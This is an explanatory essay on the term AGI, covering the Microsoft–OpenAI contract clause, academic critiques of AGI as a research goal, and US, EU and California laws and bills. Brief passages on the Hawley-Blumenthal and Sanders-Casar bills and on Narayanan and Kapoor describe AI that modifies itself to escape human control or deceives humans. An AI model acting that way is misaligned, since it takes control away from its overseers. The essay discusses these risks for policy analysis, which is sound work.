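- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods for developing models, until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. (The models' architecture, weights and code did not count as research, so Microsoft would keep those.)
- Microsoft's license would remain exclusive until AGI, and so would the right of Azure, its cloud platform, to host the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

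Microsoft also won the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to keep its models under a computing limit far above what leading models used at the time.

OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had reached AGI, but such a finding was still worth a lot of money to it. OpenAI's revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and 20% of that is $4 billion a year. Even if revenue had stopped growing, a finding of AGI at the end of 2027 instead of the end of 2030 would have saved the company $12 billion.

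It is not clear what happened to the profit test. The new agreement removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, so the test no longer had a maximum profit to refer to, unless the contract gave $100 billion as a fixed sum. On February 27, 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their own relationship was unaffected. They wrote that "the contractual definition of AGI" and the process for judging it remained the same, but did not give the definition (OpenAI, 2026).

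### A system that solves famous problems but earns little

Suppose that in January 2026 OpenAI built a system that proved several famous mathematical conjectures with almost no human help. Universities and a few chip designers pay $300 million a year to use it, which is less than it costs to run, and hardly anyone has tried it on ordinary office work. OpenAI wants to call the system AGI, and Microsoft does not.

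Under the Charter's wording, the proofs count for little, because very few people earn a living by proving theorems. OpenAI would have to show that the same system could also do most other paid work better than people do. That claim might well be true, and low sales would not refute it, since businesses can be slow to adopt a tool that works, but it would be hard to prove. *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a column in The Daily Star, asks whether anyone can measure a system's performance against this standard before it is in wide use, or while legal or ethical concerns hold its use back. It adds that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define.

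If the profit test requires actual profits, the machine clearly fails it. If the test requires only the ability to make them, OpenAI could argue that drug companies and banks would pay enormous sums for a machine that reasons this well, and Microsoft could predict lower profits, but both would be forecasting the spending of customers who had not yet bought anything.

The panel would have acted only if OpenAI declared AGI, and its decision might have depended on who its members were. Labor economists would probably have asked how many occupations the system could take over, while mathematicians might have been readier to accept that a system able to prove difficult theorems could also learn ordinary work such as bookkeeping. A majority vote would have settled the dispute between the companies without clarifying the definition of AGI.

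A finding that AGI had been achieved would also have had an odd result. OpenAI could have stopped sharing revenue from ChatGPT, its most popular product, because a different system that earned almost nothing had qualified as AGI. Microsoft would have kept the right to use that system through 2032.

### Why the companies dropped the clause

On April 27, 2026, two months after the joint statement, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published identical announcements of another amendment. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but other companies could now license them too, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling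 OpenAI's models on Azure, which had been 20% according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

The announcements did not mention AGI, the panel or the rights to research. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in effect. *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026) reported that the panel had been dropped and that nothing in the deal now depended on a declaration of AGI. When an internal OpenAI model produced its proof for the Navier–Stokes problem that September, the payments to Microsoft did not depend on whether anyone called the model AGI.

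One explanation for the change is that AGI was too vague to put in a contract. The column in The Daily Star takes this view, calling the clause neither concrete nor easily observable. The history of the clause gives this view some support. The companies began with a definition that each could read in its own favor, then added a sum of money and later a panel, but they still had no published test. AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* likewise contrasts the certainty of the new terms with a concept that experts cannot define or measure.

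But contracts often contain vague words such as "reasonable" and "material", and courts decide what they mean when the parties disagree. OpenAI never declared AGI, so nobody learned whether the panel could have done the same for "AGI". The October 2025 agreement also suggests that Microsoft was concerned about more than vagueness. A fair panel would have been enough to protect it from a false declaration of AGI, but Microsoft also obtained the rights to models built after AGI, which protected it if the declaration was true.

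The timing suggests commercial motives. The companies had confirmed the definition in February, and it was no vaguer by April. But OpenAI's relationship with Amazon, which planned to invest up to $50 billion, had changed. The February statement required "stateless" requests, which the model answers without remembering earlier ones, to run on Azure even if they came through OpenAI's work with Amazon. The Decoder cites reporting by The Information that OpenAI's plan to sell its products on Amazon's cloud set off the new talks, because Microsoft thought the plan might breach their contract. Directions on Microsoft (2026) also reports that Microsoft hinted at a dispute over the Amazon deal but took no legal action. That April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in a memo reported by Index.vn that the partnership with Microsoft limited OpenAI's reach among businesses.

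The wish to sell through other clouds explains why Microsoft lost its exclusive rights, but it does not fully explain why the revenue share stopped depending on AGI. The companies could have opened up the other clouds and still had OpenAI pay until a panel verified that it had reached AGI. The vagueness of AGI probably mattered here because it made the payments hard to value. They might have ended within a year or continued for decades, which is awkward for a company reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. The total is now capped, at $38 billion according to The Information. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue, and PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) forecasts that this will happen around 2028. PitchBook also calculates that without the cap, OpenAI could not cover its own spending before its infrastructure bills peak.

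Microsoft accepted a limit on the payments, but it also gained, because a finding that AGI had been reached could no longer end them early. Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026) reports that Nadella told investors Microsoft had a leading model "royalty-free" through 2032 and fully planned to exploit it.

Commercial motives therefore better explain why the clause ended when it did, and they would probably have ended it even if AGI had been precisely defined. A better test would have made the date of AGI easier to predict, but Microsoft would have been no more willing to lose its rights on that date. By October 2025 Microsoft had already negotiated away the consequence of AGI that would have hurt it most, and six months later OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent again, this time to sell through Amazon.

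## The proposal to stop using AGI as the goal of AI research

Microsoft and OpenAI took AGI out of their contract in 2026, but OpenAI kept it in its mission, and many researchers still treat it as the goal of their field. In 2025, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 16 researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits, urged the field to stop using AGI as its "north star", a single distant goal that guides all its work. They did not define AGI or predict whether anyone would build it.

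Four stronger claims often accompany the proposal: that general intelligence does not exist, that nobody can define AGI, that reaching it would not be a milestone, and that the idea serves mainly to raise money. They rest on different premises, and someone could accept the proposal while rejecting all four.

### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" that keep researchers from choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

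People fall into the *illusion of consensus* when they use the same word and assume they share a goal. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, told President Donald Trump at the White House to expect AGI within his term. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the proposal and works at the AI company Hugging Face, told Hendrix she wondered what listeners thought Son meant (*Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, 2025). One listener might have pictured software for office work and another a tool for winning wars, and both could have welcomed the prediction.

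Vague goals also *supercharge bad science*, because it is hard to design an experiment that could disprove a vague claim. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a 2022 paper whose authors presented their model as a step toward AGI. The model could connect objects with their wider visual context, and the authors took this as evidence of "imagination" without asking whether it corresponded to human imagination. Researchers may also try a model on many tasks and then report the successes as if they had predicted them. Almost any success will seem to confirm a prediction as vague as "progress toward AGI".

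*Presuming value-neutrality* is the mistake of treating a choice about what matters as purely technical. In 2007 Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of "universal intelligence" that adds up an agent's success in every environment a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. A hospital ward takes far more bits to describe than a game of tic-tac-toe, so skill at nursing would barely affect the score. Legg and Hutter had to choose these weights, even though the formula looks neutral.

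In the *goal lottery*, luck or money decides which goals researchers pursue. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, became popular again in the 2010s partly because chips that do many calculations at once happened to be available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think incentives also explain definitions of AGI based on economic value, like OpenAI's. Such a definition suits a company that sells to businesses, but it ignores unpaid work such as looking after elderly parents.

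The name *generality debt* comes from "technical debt", the work that programmers put off until later, when it takes more effort. Mitchell complains that developers train models on newspapers, blog posts, fan fiction and pictures of cats, call the result "general", and never establish what the model has learned. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but nobody can list those conditions for a system that is supposed to work in any environment.

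The last trap, *normalized exclusion*, is about who chooses the goals. Mitchell once worked for a company that made assistive technology, where the aim was to help particular people and AGI was irrelevant. A developer of speech devices has to ask users what they need, but someone building a system meant to do everything may see no reason to consult anyone in particular. Cost also excludes people, since even top universities have a fraction of the computing power of large companies.

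Most of these problems are real, but it is less clear how much AGI contributes to them. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that all the bad-science problems in the paper exist independently of AGI, but that the vagueness of the term makes them much worse. The paper supports this with examples but does not compare research that aims at AGI with similar research that doesn't, so the size of the effect is unknown.

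### Many specific goals instead of one

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals specifically enough for others to judge whether a system has met them. They also want the field to pursue many goals by many methods, for example by spreading computing power more evenly instead of using most of it for AGI. Finally, they want users, data annotators, researchers from other disciplines and the people affected by AI to help choose the goals.

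Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reject keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better, though they concede that work such as Google DeepMind's levels of AGI may avoid some of the traps. They object partly because people usually want AGI as a goal so that the field has a single vision, which conflicts with having many. They also think the word has so much cultural significance that no definition will stop people from projecting utopias and catastrophes onto it. If the field must have a common goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

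The suggestion that AI research should aim at "benefiting human beings" is hard to reconcile with the proposal's call for specificity. That goal is vaguer than AGI, and OpenAI already says that its AGI will benefit all of humanity. The proposal's defense is that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs. That is true of a particular product with particular users, but not of a whole field.

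A field can share a common goal and still pursue specific ones. Google DeepMind has pursued AGI since it was founded, yet it also built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists can test those predictions against shapes measured in a laboratory. The case for many goals is stronger for money and computing, because a chip that is training a general model can't be used for anything else at the same time, but that argument would be just as strong if AGI were perfectly defined.

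### Whether general intelligence exists

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Her main reason is that mental abilities trade off against each other. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, she describes how her two-year-old son, with a spoon and an avocado, banged the avocado and turned it over but ate little or none of it. He was exploring, which is how people discover what things do, whereas an adult would have exploited existing knowledge and eaten it. Gopnik thinks schools and IQ tests mostly reward exploiting knowledge, and that this somewhat hinders exploration.

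If Gopnik is right, no mind can be at its best in both ways at once, but it could still be good at each in turn. She compares childhood to simulated annealing, a computer method that starts with wild guesses and gradually settles into small improvements, so a single program can do both. Her interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, also pointed out that openness to experience correlates with higher IQ, which we wouldn't expect from a simple trade-off.

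Most definitions of AGI don't require a single underlying ability. A system could meet them with many separate abilities, just as decathletes both sprint and put the shot, although the two events favor different bodies. Gopnik's argument is stronger against the idea that intelligence is one quantity and that a machine with more of it would be better at everything.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, compares general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning materials gave off. They abandoned the idea when oxygen explained burning better. In the abstract of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, Vallor asks scientists to help push the concept of general intelligence out of research and policy too. She thinks people should ask which capabilities humanity and the planet need but lack, instead of when AGI will arrive.

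The comparison with phlogiston works only if general intelligence is also supposed to explain something. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, accepts much of Vallor's argument but compares AGI to a word processor. No science has identified a single ability to process words, yet word processors took over a recognizable set of office tasks that employers had once hired many people to do. AGI could likewise be a machine that does enough intellectual work for employers to stop hiring people for it. Vallor's question about what people need is a good one, but a translator deciding whether to retrain also needs to know whether such a machine is coming.

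Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has a different objection. He thinks people seem general only to themselves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, uses chess as an example. Ordinary computers easily beat Magnus Carlsen, one of the best human players ever, so he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

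They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of learning is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if a program has to predict whether 0 or 1 comes after the digits 1, 1, each prediction is right for one of the two possible sequences, so neither is better on average if both sequences count equally. But the problems people care about contain far more patterns than a random sample of all possible problems would. The theorem rules out a machine that is best at everything, but few definitions of AGI require one.

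Goldfeder and colleagues reply that a definition limited to human tasks contradicts itself, because a system that meets it is not truly general. This is an objection to the name, and something can be called general without covering every case, as a general hospital is without treating every illness.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argues that brains are general because, given enough time, memory and data, they could learn anything a computer can compute. This standard is too easy to meet, because a 1980s home computer with unlimited time and memory could in theory run any learning program too. His better argument is that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent chess and build airliners. AGI usually refers to this kind of breadth, even if it covers a tiny part of all possible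 problems.

### Whether AGI can be defined

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist who wrote a book called *Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks the term cannot be defined. The best definition Togelius (2025) can construct in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* is a system that does about 90% of economically important tasks, apart from physical ones, as well and as cheaply as an average professional. He rejects this definition because those tasks keep changing. Monks copied books by hand and typesetters arranged type until machines took over. Taken literally, he says, the definition means that humanity has already reached AGI several times.

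That conclusion is too quick, because his definition requires one system to do nearly all the tasks, and neither the printing press nor the spellchecker came close. But changing tasks are a real problem for the definition. If the list consists of tasks that were valuable in January 2025, AGI will mean something else next year. If it includes every task that people will ever find valuable, nobody can test for AGI.

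Economists face the same problem when they measure inflation. People stop buying typewriters and start buying phones, so statisticians price a fixed basket of goods and update it regularly. This measure is imperfect, but few people conclude that inflation can't be defined. Togelius grants that a dated list is a viable definition of something, and his only objection is that it is disappointingly short-lived. His argument therefore shows that no definition of this kind can be both permanent and testable, which is a weaker conclusion than the one he draws.

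Togelius's advice to stop using the term does not depend on that conclusion. When someone predicts AGI by a certain year, one listener may imagine robots, another a godlike being, and a third a chatbot that writes good code. He asks writers to replace "AGI" with something more precise each time, and warns that this may change their argument, often by narrowing it.

### Whether AGI is a milestone

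In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology in May 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no particular level of AI ability has special significance. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because an explosion is unmistakable, and the bomb helped end a war within weeks of its first test. They expect AGI to have no such clear threshold, and its economic effects to take decades, because firms have to develop products, train staff and reorganize work. They conclude that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety.

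Even if they are right about the pace, their conclusion doesn't follow, because slow changes can still require early decisions, such as a student's choice of a career that will last 40 years. A declaration of AGI can also have consequences because people have agreed that it will, as Microsoft and OpenAI did in their contract at the time.

On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people allow it to act on. A model that can design a laboratory experiment has no power over a laboratory until someone connects it to the equipment. They argue that people can withhold power however capable AI becomes, and that businesses will have strong reasons to do so. The distinction is useful, but someone deciding whether to connect the model needs to know how capable it is. The argument also assumes that restrictions designed for one system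 will hold against a more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI able to improve itself could cause sudden changes, and they recommend early warning systems for it. They point out that either AGI or this ability could arrive without the other, which is a good reason to watch for the ability directly.

They criticize OpenAI's definition because whether AI outperforms people at most work depends on the world as well as on the AI. For example, an AI can't outperform medical researchers if nobody lets it run large trials on patients. This makes a laboratory test of AGI difficult, but not meaningless. A newly qualified surgeon no hospital has hired may still be a good surgeon, and people can similarly ask how well an AI would do a job if they let it.

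### AGI as a way to raise money

Belsunces Gonçalves's argument about "deep hype" is that promoters of AGI use uncertainty about it to hold investors' attention. The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty, including what AGI means, when it will come and how anyone will profit from it. Investors have to hurry in case AGI is near, but nobody can yet accuse the promoters of failing, because it may be far away. This uncertainty suits venture capital, which backs companies with no immediate profits in the hope of enormous returns. The paper's main example is the funding round of up to $40 billion that OpenAI announced in 2025.

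Belsunces Gonçalves concludes that AGI is less a product of scientific progress than of financial and political agendas. But people can raise money with true promises as well as false ones, so a goal's appeal to investors doesn't show that it is empty. The paper avoids this objection by treating AGI as technically infeasible, although elsewhere it describes AGI's feasibility as controversial.

The deep hype theory is also hard to test, as Hassabis's statements show. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he called existing systems "nowhere near" AGI, a statement unlikely to excite investors. Later that year, according to The Decoder, he said humanity was in the foothills of the singularity, a point at which AI would transform the world beyond recognition. Deep hype could explain both statements, since it allows AGI to be both near and far, but it would have explained them equally well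 in the opposite order.

Giving up the term "AGI" would probably not reduce the hype very much, because investors seem to respond to the promise of advanced AI whatever it is called. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", and his company has still raised tens of billions of dollars.

### The case for keeping the term

Defenders of the concept of AGI accept that it has no sharp boundary. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (February 2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that people can still recognize clear cases, for example that humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. They set aside the view that general intelligence does not exist even in humans as too far removed from most discussion of AI, so they do not answer Gopnik's objection.

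People can also agree on the clear cases and still disagree about everything in between. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the cognitive tasks humans can do, but then call it biased to demand human abilities that involve movement. Someone can still get the verdict they want by choosing which abilities count.

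Still, vague concepts can guide a great deal of work. Gopnik compares general intelligence to life, which some 19th-century scientists hoped to explain by a single ingredient. Biologists found many processes instead, but they kept using the word, and space agencies still look for life on other planets. "Recession" is vague too. The committee that dates American recessions looks for a significant decline in activity across the economy, and it announced only in December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor object that people will recognize AGI only in retrospect, but economists can identify recessions only in retrospect too, and governments still prepare for them.

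A rough idea of AGI can help people prepare in the same way. A government that gets much of its revenue from wage taxes should consider what it would do if machines could perform most desk work, whether "most" means 60% or 90%. Legg, who suggested the term AGI, now talks about "minimal AGI", meaning agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks. This keeps the general idea but allows for degrees of it.

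The best argument for the concept of AGI is that it captures a risk to workers that a list of narrow capabilities could miss: losing all their alternatives at once. A translator replaced by AI can train as a paralegal, but retraining may not help if the same AI can also do legal research, bookkeeping and whatever else the translator might learn. Togelius, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people have always moved on to new kinds of work. But they did so when machines could do only some jobs, and that history is much less reassuring if a machine can learn the new jobs too.

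AI has also become more general, as the idea of AGI suggested it would. In the early 2000s, developers built one program to read zip codes and another to detect credit card fraud, while today a single model can attempt both. Goldfeder and colleagues maintain that specialized systems will usually outperform general ones because they don't use resources on unrelated tasks. But a general system can use specialized ones. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model with Internet access could play superhuman chess by downloading a chess program. However, models became general well before they matched people at most tasks, so the term was a better guide to the breadth of AI systems than to timing.

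### Objections that apply only to AGI

Much of the criticism would apply to any contested concept. Definitions of health also contain judgments about what is good, and companies exaggerate the prospects of quantum computing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say on their conference slides that contested ideas are a problem only when people ignore the tensions in them. Togelius's point about changing tasks applies to anything economists measure over a long period.

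Other objections are more specific to AGI. Hardly anyone proposes fairness, unlike AGI, as the single goal of a science or expects it to arrive in a particular year. Promoters of nuclear fusion have made grand promises for decades, but physicists can at least compare the energy a reaction releases with the energy they put in. No test for AGI is as widely accepted, and companies have a lot to gain by announcing they have reached it. Mitchell predicted in 2025 that some would make that claim, if only because of the money already spent.

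Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that "AGI" was once a useful term but no longer is. She thinks vague words are useful as long as listeners understand roughly what the speaker means. When all AI was narrow, the differences between definitions of AGI hardly mattered, because every definition described something far away. But AI has improved unevenly, so current systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others. One person discussing AGI may now mean an existing chatbot with tools, another an AI that could run civilization without humans, and a third a machine that works exactly like a brain. The comparison with recessions also fails here, because employment, incomes and production usually fall together, whereas the abilities that make up AGI have not risen together.

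Toner recommends that people name the specific change they mean, such as AI that can do all AI research without people, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. For the risk to workers, she suggests "AI that is as adaptable as humans", which is close to a learning-based definition of AGI, so she keeps the concept under another name. For AI far beyond today's, she would use "superintelligence", because it is still distant enough for a vague word to be useful. By her reasoning, the word will stop being useful once AI meets some definitions of superintelligence but not others.

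## How laws and governments use the term AGI

Vague terms cause more trouble in law than in conversation, because a company's duties or an engineer's prison sentence may depend on what the terms cover. American politicians have used "AGI" and "superintelligence" in a spending recommendation, a defense law and a proposed ban. The European Union and California regulate the most advanced AI models without using either term, and identify those models mainly by the amount of computing used to train them.

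### AGI in government planning

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that this was the top recommendation of 32. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment its highest priority rating, which makes suppliers fill those orders first.

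The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are two different standards. A system that equaled a competent adult in every domain might meet the first. To meet the second, it would have to beat the best mathematicians at mathematics and the best novelists at writing novels, and most people would call such a system superintelligence. The program's purpose is to win a race, but officials could not tell from this definition whether the United States had won or when Congress should stop funding the program.

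Congress wrote the term AGI into law in December 2025, in section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 (reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy). The section requires the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials and officers to plan for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The committee must study where the technology is heading, whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and how commanders could override an AI. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, count the committee among the most notable of the act's nearly two dozen AI provisions.

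The section defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, as the legal site Lawfare points out. An earlier version was a bill for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", which Senator Mike Rounds introduced in the U.S. Congress in July 2025. It defined AGI as systems that have "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The enacted section covers a broader subject and gives the committee a different name. Leaving out the definition probably did little harm, because whether or not AGI arrives, the committee must meet every three months and no company gains or loses.

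### Bills that define superintelligence

Definitions matter more in bills that impose duties on companies. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*. It would require developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and to hand over the model's code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused would pay at least $1 million a day.

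The bill also defines artificial superintelligence, by three conditions that a system must meet or be easy to modify to meet:

- It can work autonomously for long stretches, in open-ended environments and toward broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control, which would pose "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

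The performance condition requires only parity with people, so it describes what most researchers would call AGI. The self-modification condition is harder to apply because it combines "potentially" with "could plausibly", and because nobody could confirm the risk to humanity without the kind of investigation that a definition is supposed to prompt. But no fine depends on these conditions. They describe what the Energy Department should watch for while it prepares options for Congress, which could include nationalization.

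In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, and their definition of it changed within the month. An early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A chatbot that translates, writes code and passes law exams as well as people do could arguably have met that description already. By September 23, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, a system had to exceed human performance "across most domains". Both versions also covered systems that could disempower humanity.

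The later wording excludes systems that only match human performance, but it still doesn't specify whether a system has to outperform average adults or experts. It also resembles OpenAI's definition of AGI, so if the bill passed, pursuing the company's mission might come close to being a crime. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that people who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Neither the House nor the Senate version has become law.

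Sanders and Casar's bill supplements its definition with a compute threshold and a list of capabilities. It would pause work on models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. A tester could check for these capabilities without settling what general intelligence is. But some are much too broad as described, because even a poker program that bluffs can deceive humans.

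### The "Super Intelligence" order

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but they don't have to rewrite old regulations or contracts. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new name "conveys the true capabilities" of today's technology. A week before signing the order, Trump told the United Nations that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

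The order's full text, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same definition that "artificial intelligence" has in the U.S. Code. That definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set, including a spam filter. The Navy's instructions, described in *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications*, state that modern systems surpass traditional definitions of AI, but they still adopt the existing legal definition.

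Law firms advised clients that little had changed. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order does not change any statute, impose duties on private companies or set penalties. Trump's statements went further than the order. In October he wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". According to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, he announced on November 28 that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory.

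Toner expected progress in AI to eventually end the usefulness of the word "superintelligence", but the order has already made it less useful in Washington. Researchers use the word for AI far beyond the best human minds, but in a federal report it may now refer to software as simple as a spam filter. The day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He was describing an ordinary industrial policy if he meant AI in general, but promising to encourage what the bill would ban if he meant the word in the researchers' sense.

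Other officials have kept the old term. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near actual superintelligence. Giella also found both terms in federal documents. In one announcement of awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", half of the 12 projects listed had "AI" in their names.

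The order could still have legal consequences. It gave the president's science adviser until November 28 to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence that reflects the abilities of the newest systems. Only Congress can enact the definition. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" throughout federal law with a term limited to highly capable systems, laws that rely on the current definition could stop covering a simple program that ranks job applicants. *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, an article on the legal site Mondaq by lawyers at the firm Wiley, also warns that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws and international standards.

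### Computing thresholds in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models", a term that resembles AGI but has a different meaning. The Act defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition does not mention human ability, so a model can be general-purpose and still do worse than a typical adult at most things. Developers must document these models, summarize their training data and adopt a copyright policy.

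Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, where an operation is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For most language models, engineers can estimate the total as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens, the chunks of text the model learns from. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and the training program uses about four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector can check this against the hardware. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training should last about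 87 days.

A company whose model passes the 10²⁵ threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a company whose model is below the threshold, after considering the model's test results, its autonomy and how many people and businesses use it.

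California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Developers of models above the threshold, which the law calls "frontier models", must publish a report with each new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to kill more than 50 people with a biological weapon. Each company chooses its own thresholds for deciding whether a model's abilities are dangerous, but must explain them in the framework.

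### One model under seven texts

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains the 500-billion-parameter model described above and prepares to sell it in Europe and the United States. The model does most office tasks about as well as an average employee. It beats most people on written exams but loses to good specialists, and it can't learn a new job without retraining. With its safeguards turned off, it gives a chemist real help designing a nerve agent. The table treats the two bills as if Congress had passed them.

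| Text | Effect on the company | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| US-China commission's recommendation | None | Whether the country has acquired AGI |
| Defense act, section 1535 | None; the Pentagon plans for such systems | None that affects the company |
| "Super Intelligence" order | None; federal agencies call the model SI | None |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | None, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations | How much computing it used |
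| Sanders-Casar bill | A pause, and possibly a permanent ban | Whether the model exceeds people in most domains |
| EU AI Act | Notification, testing and incident reports | Whether the model is an exception |
| California's law | None, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations | How much computing it used |

The same model would have to meet the EU's heavier duties but would fall outside California's law, although it would be just as helpful to a chemist in either place. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a prosecutor seeking a permanent ban could cite the exam results, and the company could reply that its model performs worse than specialists. Both would be right, because the definition does not specify which people to compare the model with. A court would have to choose the comparison group, as the expert panel in Microsoft and OpenAI's contract might have had to. Evidence about the nerve agent would be easier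 to judge, because testers could give chemists part of the design problem, with and without the model, and compare their results.

Now suppose the company uses four times as much computing to train a second model, which turns out no better. At 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, this model falls under California's law and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. A rival then finds a more efficient method and trains an equally able model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below every computing threshold in the table. The European Commission could still single out the rival's model, and the ban on weapons-related abilities would still apply, because neither depends on how the developer trained it.

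### Whether to use AGI or a threshold

The main advantage of a computing threshold is that a company can calculate how much computing a model will need before training starts, so a regulator can require tests before anyone uses the model. A rule triggered by AGI could apply only after people had tested the finished system and agreed on what the results meant. They might take years to agree, and the developer would have a strong reason to prolong the argument if a finding of AGI meant a shutdown.

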